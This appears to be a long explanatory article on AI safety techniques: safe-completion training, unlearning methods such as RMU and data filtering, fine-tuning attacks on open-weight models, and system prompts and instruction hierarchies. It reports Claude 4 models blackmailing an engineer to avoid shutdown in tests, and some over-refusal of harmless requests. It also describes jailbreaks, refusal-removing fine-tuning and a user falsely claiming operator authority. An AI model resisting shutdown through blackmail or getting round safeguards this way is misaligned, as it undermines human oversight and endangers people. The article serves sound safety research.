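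With GPT-5, OpenAI began training the model to judge the content of its answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model answers harmless requests directly. When the general subject is safe but the details would be dangerous, it gives a safe-completion, a high-level answer that leaves out anything a person could act on. When it can't safely help at all, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives. It also declines if the user states an intention to do harm, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

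Reinforcement learning then scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), and the reward is the product:

r = h × s

Suppose a detailed answer to the pyrotechnics question gets h = 1 and s = 0, a bare "I can't help with that" gets h = 0.1 and s = 1, and an answer that refers the user to professional standards and the manufacturer's data gets h = 0.6 and s = 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the third. Because the helpfulness score counts useful alternatives as well as direct answers, the model gets a higher reward for offering a safe alternative than for only refusing.

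Yuan and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment by training two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5. That comparison is closer to what customers use, but the two models also differ in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition. Safety fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think most of the additional failures were minor.

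Human ratings are a better check because the reviewers did not see OpenAI's rules. They judged 90% of answers safe after safe-completion training and 87% after refusal training, which the researchers treat as equivalent. In direct comparisons, reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful 30% of the time, with the rest tied.

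The failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, but only 14.7% of GPT-5's. These percentages don't show how often either model gave an unsafe answer. A model that tends to leave out details will probably do less damage when it misjudges a request.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on answers that explain a refusal or offer a safer alternative. *PsychoSafe* (2026) uses psychology to make refusals more useful to people in high-risk situations, and shows that fine-tuning can build this style into a model's weights.

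### Requests that the data doesn't cover

A developer can't write an example for every situation, and models sometimes fail to apply what they have learned to a slightly different one. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", was more likely to comply with harmful instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house", than a model trained on safety examples phrased as instructions.

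The output format can matter just as much. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* covers a model that can answer questions about an image or locate objects in it. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 78.0% of harmful requests in one test when asked to answer in words, but only 9.7% when asked to locate something. Fine-tuning raised the second figure to 96.5%. The model then refused 97.2% of requests to locate something for harming a person, but still only 64.0% when the target was property and 59.0% when it was the robot itself.

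In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced this mainly to safety training data that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In the tests, the model worked as an agent with tools, and in that unfamiliar setting it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pre-training, including from stories about AI.

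One remedy is to add examples of the missing situation. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, and first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. This reduced bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. They then regenerated the answers with system prompt instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The model did the right thing in both sets of answers, but in the new set it also explained why, and training on that set reduced bad behavior to about 3%.

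The most efficient data looked quite different from the tests: conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. As the last step in producing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how it wants Claude to behave. Without that step, the rate of bad behavior was 19% instead of about 1%.

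Training on scenarios that resemble a test also makes the test less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. Kutasov and colleagues caution that Opus 4.5's score of zero on these tests covers only the situations they thought to include.

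### What else a model learns from the examples

Any set of fine-tuning examples is consistent with more than one lesson. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, for example, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents explaining these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents explaining them by a liking for American culture. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

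The researchers then trained models on documents explaining a set of principles, followed by example conversations, and ran the kind of agent tests in which Claude 4 had misbehaved. Harmful behavior fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. A version of deliberative alignment, without the documents, reduced it to 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, deliberative alignment caught up on the second model, so the documents may matter less to a company that has plenty of examples.

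OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AI systems that choose to behave well, and another on documents about systems that behave badly. The two models differed on multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, but when tested as agents, neither differed significantly from a model that was not trained on such documents.

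The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. OpenAI left out safety fine-tuning to isolate the effect of the documents, but Li and colleagues found that documents and example conversations worked far better together than either did alone. The missing fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% with documents and only a general set of chats. Their documents discussed Claude's constitution and character at length, while OpenAI's mostly described AI systems making choices in fictional scenarios, so the content of the documents may matter more than the amount.

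Training a model on conversations, without any documents, can also improve its behavior in other situations. In June 2026, OpenAI described a model whose usual reinforcement learning included a small share of conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and concern for human well-being. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of beneficial trait training make AI models*, the model improved on 44 of 53 separate benchmarks. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* also reports that fine-tuning Gemini 3 Flash on chats instilled traits that held up in unfamiliar situations.

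Harmful behavior learned from narrow training data can also spread to other tasks. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a model that, after training on a narrow set of face images, responded to a general question about a picture with an unrelated story about skydiving. A judge model gave the response a misalignment score of 95. Further training on harmless examples lowered the score to 55, but the new response was still judgmental and full of stereotypes.

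### Erosion by later fine-tuning

Operators often fine-tune a model again for their own purposes, and this can weaken its refusals even if their data contains nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two safety-trained models on three harmless tasks and measured how often each model then gave harmful answers. They also tried a modified loss that holds the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values:

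| Later fine-tuning task | Llama-2-7B-Chat, standard loss | Llama-2-7B-Chat, modified loss | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, standard loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summarizing conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |

Fine-tuning eroded safety severely in some cases and barely in others, so an operator can't assume a model is still safe because a different model stayed safe after the same training. The only way to find out is to repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning.

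*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken safety training. Safety training may affect only the first few tokens of a response or a small part of the weights, so a little further training can undo it. Fine-tuning may also return the model toward its pre-trained behavior, since pre-training involved vastly more data. Some types of fine-tuning content also override safety training more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* points to how inclined the model was to refuse an example's instruction before fine-tuning, and whether the example's answer complies with that instruction.

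The success of the modified loss supports the first explanation, at least for Llama. It reduced performance only slightly on the summaries and database queries, though accuracy on the mathematics task was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. It also helped against deliberate sabotage. After standard fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time, compared with 4.6% under the modified loss. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service could apply such a loss to every customer's job, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

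## Can fine-tuning remove what a model is able to do?

Even a loss function that protects refusals during later fine-tuning leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights. Unlearning is meant to remove that knowledge so that a jailbreak can't recover it. Methods that rely on fine-tuning alone have mostly just kept the model from revealing the knowledge when asked directly, and a modest amount of further training brings it back. Removing it permanently has required more drastic steps, such as rebuilding much of the network or controlling what the model learns in pre-training.

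### Two tests for missing knowledge

A model that knows about a poison but refuses to discuss it needs little further training to reveal what it knows, much less than a model with no knowledge of the poison would need to learn about it. Researchers therefore question a model directly and then measure how much further training it takes to restore the skill.

For direct questioning, many of them use WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, explain that experts wrote questions about information that leads to the most dangerous knowledge or is closely related to it, because publishing that knowledge itself would help attackers. Testers check which of the letters A to D the model gives the highest probability, and random guessing scores about 25%. Because the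 model doesn't have to write an answer, a trained refusal is less of an obstacle.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a retraining test. They fine-tuned a model on some of the facts it was supposed to have lost, then asked about other facts that nobody could infer from those. Any improvement on the other facts has to come from information that was still in the weights. They calculated

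recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) ÷ (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

For example, if the original model scores 70% and the unlearned one scores 63%, the recovery rate is 63 ÷ 70, or 0.9. A model that guessed among four answers would score about 25%, for a rate of about 0.36, so the rate wouldn't fall to zero even if the knowledge were completely removed.

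### How RMU works

Li and colleagues also introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later researchers often use as the method to beat. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU fine-tunes the model to spoil the activations for dangerous text at one fairly early layer, while leaving them alone for ordinary text. The loss is

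L = ‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + a·‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

- x_forget is a passage of dangerous text. For biology, the researchers used papers related to the WMDP questions.
- x_retain is a passage of ordinary text, in this case from Wikipedia.
- h gives the activations at the chosen layer in the model during training, and h₀ gives them in a frozen copy of the original model.
- u is a list of random numbers, scaled to a length of 1, that stays the same throughout training.
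- c sets the length of the target, c·u.
- a sets how much the second term counts relative to the first.
- ‖ ‖² is a squared distance: subtract one list from the other, square each difference and add up the results. RMU averages this over the tokens in a passage.

For Zephyr-7B, a small open model, c was 6.5 and a was 1,200. In a layer with only two activations per token and u = (0.6, 0.8), the target would be (3.9, 5.2). A dangerous token with activations (0.1, 0.2) would add 3.8² + 5.0² = 39.4 to the loss, and training can reduce this by moving the activations toward the target. But if just one of an ordinary token's two activations drifts by 0.2, the second term adds 1,200 × 0.04 = 48. The loss is therefore lowest if the layer learns to tell dangerous text from ordinary text and changes its output only for the dangerous text.

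The target direction has no meaning. An earlier version of the method steered activations toward a direction meant to represent a novice. The researchers then found that the benefit came from making the activations larger. Later layers have trouble processing such large activations. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that this kind of steering lowers the model's confidence in each token it writes. The model then gives wrong or nonsensical answers instead of declining, as a refusal-trained model would.

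The table gives accuracy before and after RMU. MMLU is a test of general knowledge in 57 subjects.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Scores on hazardous knowledge fell almost to the level of guessing, while scores on general knowledge fell by only one or two points. An automated jailbreak, tested on two prompts, got answers from the original Yi-34B in fewer than 50 steps but only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500.

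However, a model that knew no dangerous biology could still score well above 25% on this test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions, which is higher than all three RMU models scored. The RMU models' low scores fit Dang and colleagues' explanation better than ignorance, since a model that can't process the topic can't use tricks like this either.

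### Why the knowledge comes back

Li and colleagues applied RMU to another small model, Mistral-7B, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity texts that RMU had targeted. Its score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that host their own models. These companies can run unlearning after any customer fine-tunes a model and before anyone uses the result. This is a reasonable defense for hosted models, but it doesn't help once the weights are public.

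Deeb and Roger got the same result with RMU and other methods. For facts that the model had learned in pre-training, retraining restored accuracy to near its original level. Retraining recovered the facts even when the unlearning was so aggressive that accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 25%.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model on both Korean and English text. By any direct test, it could no longer use Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean, the one originally trained on both languages learned it much faster.

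Fine-tuning on outputs can reach a perfect score and still leave the skill in the weights, because the loss rewards the model for behaving as if it were ignorant. A small change that blocks the knowledge from reaching the output is enough to produce that behavior. RMU may be especially easy to undo because it changes only three layers. Li and colleagues themselves suggested that it perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it.

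### Copying the behavior into a new network

In the same experiment, Lee and colleagues also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the English-only model. The new network learned Korean as slowly as the model it had copied. Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. The researchers reasoned that distilling an unlearned model into a new network would transfer its useful behavior but not its hidden knowledge, because the outputs no longer showed that knowledge.

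This worked with three unlearning methods, including RMU, although the quality of the copy depends on that of the original. In a test of removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, RMU left the model with only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction. Another method left it with 80% and gave better results after distillation.

Training a new network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it:

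new weights = (1 − m) × (unlearned weights) + m × s × (random weights)

The parameter m, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old network to destroy, and s sets the strength of the random noise. Distillation from the undamaged unlearned model then restores the useful skills. A larger m makes the forgotten skill harder to relearn, but the repair requires more computation. At the strongest setting, the repaired model resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. The method used 60% to 80% of the computation needed for that retraining, and only 0.01% of the training data had to be labeled.

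The method worked less well on hazardous knowledge. Applied to Gemma-2-2B with m = 0.25 and no noise, it made the WMDP material harder to relearn, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some rival methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little repair, since they distilled on text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data. A large developer could afford to distill on far more, and if it plans to distill a model anyway, unlearning first would add little to the cost.

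### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter the pre-training data so that the model never learns what it shouldn't reveal. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A weaker version ran a classifier on the flagged documents from the final phase and restored almost half of them. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

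The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens of biology papers. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles the activations for dangerous text.

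These results are good, but they come from small models. O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered model reached 50% on WMDP biology, and a larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models can combine harmless information into a dangerous ability, even when the developer has removed everything explicitly harmful.

Filtering also depends on sorting an enormous number of documents correctly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter caught 98% of the relevant documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A stricter standard for flagging would keep more harmless documents but also let through more dangerous ones.

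### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of these labeling errors. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small share of the network's weights for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labeled as dangerous, only the reserved weights change. When it trains on text labeled as safe, the method switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Uncertain text can change any of the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

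Mislabeled text does less damage under this method than under filtering. Once the reserved weights start to specialize in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those weights, even if it is unlabeled. With filtering, a dangerous document that the filter misses changes weights throughout the network.

The researchers tested the method by removing biology from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring each version back to the level of a normal model:

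| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |

Masking therefore matched the strict filter on relearning and kept more general knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. However, it made training on general knowledge roughly 6% less efficient.

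*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to the network for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Text on virology always trains the virology module but trains the shared network only some of the time. The developer can then switch each module on or off, so one training run yields 16 combinations of skills.

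The researchers measured the remaining skill as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to predict text on the subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. Even perfect removal doesn't give 0, because a model that knows English can predict some of the words in a virology paper. With complete labels, GRAM performed about as well as models trained separately on filtered data, which needed five times as much computation. When the researchers hid half of the labels, the ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

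They also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As the models grew, their performance on the removed subjects fell further below the ordinary model's, while their performance on the retained subjects stayed close to it. That is encouraging for larger models, though the leading commercial ones are well above the tested range.

### The useful knowledge that goes too

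The average MMLU score drops only slightly after RMU, but scores in some subjects drop much more. If each of the 57 subjects counted equally, losing 35 points in one would lower the average by only 0.6 points. Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved scores in college biology and computer science but sharply reduced them in virology and computer security, where the questions were introductory. A nursing student or a junior security analyst could lose useful help even when the average barely changes.

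They also used RMU to remove harmless subjects from Zephyr-7B and checked a neighboring subject that they wanted to keep:

| Subject removed | Score on that subject | Score on the neighboring subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics: 34.6% → 29.2% | 58.6% → 57.1% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence: 71.3% → 37.0% | 58.6% → 54.5% |
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics: 45.6% → 41.2% | 58.6% → 55.0% |

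Removing economics from a model left its econometrics score mostly intact, but removing law cut its jurisprudence score nearly in half. The damage seems to depend on how much the two subjects overlap, and a developer has to measure it case by case. Li and colleagues left chemistry in place because they were unsure that the benefits of removing it would outweigh the drawbacks. They consider biology the best candidate because some of its knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programs, is mainly useful for offense, and doctors and vaccine researchers can do without it. In cybersecurity, by contrast, defenders need most of what attackers know.

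Filtering appears to cause less unintended damage. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities, but their tests of harmless knowledge left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the material they had removed. The results therefore don't show how much harmless knowledge a model loses in those subjects.

A company that hosts its own model can reduce this drawback by giving different customers different versions. Li and colleagues proposed serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. With GRAM, the company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users. Anthropic limits capability at run time by sending some Fable 5 requests to a weaker model. According to the Frontier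 Model Forum, developers currently rely more on safeguards they apply after deployment, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of those later safeguards, and it can't recall the copies if it discovers a problem. Any remaining protection must come from the weights themselves, which anyone with enough skill and computing power can change.

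OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it had trained to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before release. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In biology, a model at this level gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

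To find out, OpenAI's researchers attacked the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an expert attacker who had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its general abilities. They then trained it further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser.

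On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored above the human expert baseline. Some of the gain came from new skill, but the zero was clearly a poor measure of what the model could do. Even after the training, the model fell well short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The retrained model performed worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High capability. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing. OpenAI answered no to both questions and released gpt-oss.

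The comparison with other open models was conservative in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same hostile training and so probably underestimated their abilities. But the case for release depended on gpt-oss having limited abilities and on similar models already being available. Neither condition is a safeguard, and a more capable model could fail to meet both.

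OpenAI had also tried to limit the model's knowledge. It filtered the pre-training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. The halving seems to have had little effect, since the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general abilities and no such cut. O'Brien and colleagues got much stronger results by removing nearly all the relevant documents, so reducing the amount of data on a subject may be much less effective than leaving the subject out.

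Even thorough filtering of training data doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and supplied a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at it, but no combination of defenses held up when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This matters less if the information is easy to find, because an attacker could then read it without the model's help.

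Roland and colleagues suggested in July 2026 that a developer could use GRAM to prepare an open-weight release by deleting the dual-use modules and publishing the rest. A hosted version could keep those modules for approved customers. However, the group's retraining test used only about 500,000 tokens per subject, compared with the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the missing skill. They also tested the models before any instruction training or human feedback, and that later training could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules.

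## What can a system prompt enforce, and where does it fail?

Unlike filtering and unlearning, a system prompt doesn't affect the model's weights. Developers can use it to tell the model what product it is part of, narrow the subjects it will discuss and make refusals more likely. Current models follow such instructions most of the time, but a system prompt can't guarantee that they will.

### Why a model follows it

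The software behind a chatbot joins the system prompt, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers into one sequence of tokens, with special markers to show where each part begins. It sends the whole sequence again at every turn, and the model computes

p(next token | system prompt, conversation so far, answer so far)

A language model processes the system prompt and the user's messages together as one sequence of text. An ordinary program can keep customers out of an administrator's files because separate code checks their permissions before it opens anything, but a language model has no such check. A base model would treat the system prompt as the opening of a document and continue it in whatever way seemed likely. A chat model gives the system prompt priority only because its developer trained it to.

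Suppose a tutoring company's system prompt tells the model to help only with schoolwork, and a student asks for a cover letter for a summer job. When the model declines, the student replies that the company lifted the restriction this morning. The company could have written that sentence, but the markers that label the source of each message show that it came from the student. The software normally stops users from typing these markers, so the model has the evidence it needs to identify the source. Training determines how much weight the model gives that evidence.

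In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI developed an early form of this training by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. For the compatible ones, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of authority and trained the model to follow them all. Where a lower-ranked instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower one. The model then resisted several kinds of attack better, including jailbreaks absent from the training data, but it also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks.

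### Whose instructions come first

OpenAI sets out its ranking in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. It announced the current version on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers (OpenAI's word for operators) direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the same order in an earlier version, with the platform first, then the developer, then the user.

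According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, every rule in the Spec and every instruction has an authority level. When two conflict, the model should give priority to the letter and spirit of the higher one. OpenAI's own rules have two levels. Root rules, such as the ban on helping to make a bomb, apply whatever anyone writes in a prompt. OpenAI can adjust system-level rules through its meta system prompt, but operators and users can't. Web pages, files and tool outputs have no authority by default, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them (prompt injection).

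The ranking matters only when instructions conflict, and most instructions don't conflict with a higher-ranked rule. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which the October 2026 version replaced, told the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories that required a refusal or safe-completion. Deciding whether two instructions conflict is often harder than ranking them. For example, a cover letter might count as schoolwork if the student's class is practicing job applications. The new Spec has a section on using context to work out what people intend, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so readers learn little from them about difficult cases. He compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

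The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes a similar order. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted employer, and follow an unusual instruction if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for it. The more harm an instruction could do, the less benefit of the doubt the operator gets. Users have somewhat less authority by default, though an operator can give them more. Some protections for users hold whatever the operator writes. For example, Claude should tell people when it can't help with something, so they can look elsewhere, and it shouldn't deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

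The constitution also covers the student's trick of presenting text in a user message as the operator's. If Claude can't verify the source, it should be wary of any part that loosens a restriction. It can follow a request for more caution, since it would accept that from the user anyway.

### What standing prompts contain

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. The May 2025 prompt for Claude 4 supplied facts that the model couldn't know from training, such as the current date, and some that it might get wrong, such as the winner of the last American presidential election. It discouraged flattery and unnecessary bullet points. It also contained rules for refusing requests on subjects such as weapons and malicious code. Most of these rules repeated what Anthropic had already trained the model to do.

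xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also publishes prompts for its consumer products. An unofficial copy of one, posted under the title *Grok 4.1*, has detailed rules for tools. The model must not place images inside tables or lists, or at the end of a response, and it needs a five-digit identifier to edit an image from earlier in the conversation. A separate block of policies forbids helping people who are clearly trying to commit crimes. According to the prompt, these policies "take highest precedence", and system messages outrank user messages.

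An operator can write in the system prompt that its instructions take precedence, but a user could type the same claim into a chat. The claim works in the system prompt only to the extent that the model has been trained to accept it there and discount it elsewhere.

Anthropic's published system prompts apply only to its own apps, so an operator who builds on Claude starts without them and has to supply any facts or rules the product needs. With some models, xAI has instead placed a fixed safety prompt ahead of whatever the operator writes.

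### Many rules, long conversations and contradictions

System prompts tend to grow as operators add a rule for each new problem. Suppose a model follows each applicable rule in 98% of answers, and that failures are independent. It would follow all of 20 applicable rules in 0.98²⁰, or 67%, of answers, and all of 50 in 36%. Most answers involve only a few of the rules, so models usually do better in practice, but a longer list gives the model more chances to break a rule.

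In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write business reports that included up to 500 specified keywords. When given 500, the best model included 68% of them. Newer models probably do better, but these were simple instructions, and nobody was trying to get the models to break them.

System prompts can also lose influence during long conversations. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted away from their system prompts within eight rounds. They linked this to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. The system prompt received a smaller share of it as the conversation grew.

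Conversation length still seems to matter in 2026. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from SpaceXAI (also called xAI) reports that the model gave disallowed help in 0.04% of attacks from a standard set of jailbreaks and 1.0% of attacks from a set that worked over many turns. The two sets contain different attacks, and the test covered all of the model's safeguards together, so the system prompt may not be responsible for the difference.

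The clearest test of whether a model ranks the system prompt above the user is to have the two contradict each other. *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tested six models on pairs of conflicting formatting instructions, such as which language to use. Putting one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message did not reliably determine which one the models followed. The models often favored certain kinds of instruction wherever they appeared. They were more consistent when the text attributed an instruction to an authority, an expert or a majority. They had apparently learned more about rank from ordinary human writing than from the markers developers use to separate system and user messages. These failures don't show that refusal rules are equally weak, because formatting is a low-stakes matter on which a model might reasonably defer to the user.

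Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, used more realistic material. They built tests and fine-tuning data from prompts that people had written for OpenAI's GPT Store and for HuggingChat, a service for open models. They found that models often overlook relevant rules or fail to resolve conflicts between the system prompt and the user. Fine-tuning on realistic examples helped considerably. So did some methods that leave the weights alone, such as classifier-free guidance. In its usual form, this method runs the model both with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference:

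adjusted score = score without + γ × (score with − score without)

The scores are log-odds, and γ is a number greater than 1. Suppose a model would decline the cover letter 20% of the time without the system prompt and 60% of the time with it. With γ = 1.5, the adjusted score corresponds to a 79% chance of declining. The method requires extra computation on every token, and it can't help if the system prompt barely affects the model's prediction.

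The reasoning models that Mu and colleagues tested, from OpenAI and DeepSeek, were better at following system prompts, but the improvement was uneven. In February 2025, Mu and colleagues concluded that no existing technique could ensure that a model keeps to its system prompt. The models have improved a great deal since then.

System prompts can also reduce faults that arise without a hostile user. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) studied odd behaviors that models learn from accidental patterns in their fine-tuning data. The researchers ran an automated search for such behaviors in Claude models, then repeated it with Anthropic's published system prompts in place. With the prompts, the behaviors appeared much less often and were much less reproducible, but they did not disappear. The prompts' detailed descriptions of intended behavior may have counteracted the faults directly, or the large amount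 of added text may have weakened them. An operator who uses Claude without Anthropic's prompt may therefore see faults that are rare in the Claude app.

### Grok's refusal policy as a test case

xAI has documented several models in which a system prompt did part of the safety work. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on August 20.

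Earlier Grok models would help with serious crimes. For Grok 4, xAI wrote a basic refusal policy into the system prompt, instructing the model to decline requests that showed clear intent to cause severe, imminent harm. xAI also added a warning about jailbreaks. Separate input filters rejected requests involving biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. For hacking, xAI considered the refusal policy sufficient because the model was still much weaker than human professionals at carrying out a complete attack.

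xAI tested Grok 4 on thousands of harmful requests and had a second model judge the responses. With the refusal policy in the system prompt, the version for operators answered 0% of the requests, or 1% when the testers put a jailbreak in the system prompt. xAI observed the model reasoning about the policy and said this enabled it to refuse "far more harmful requests".

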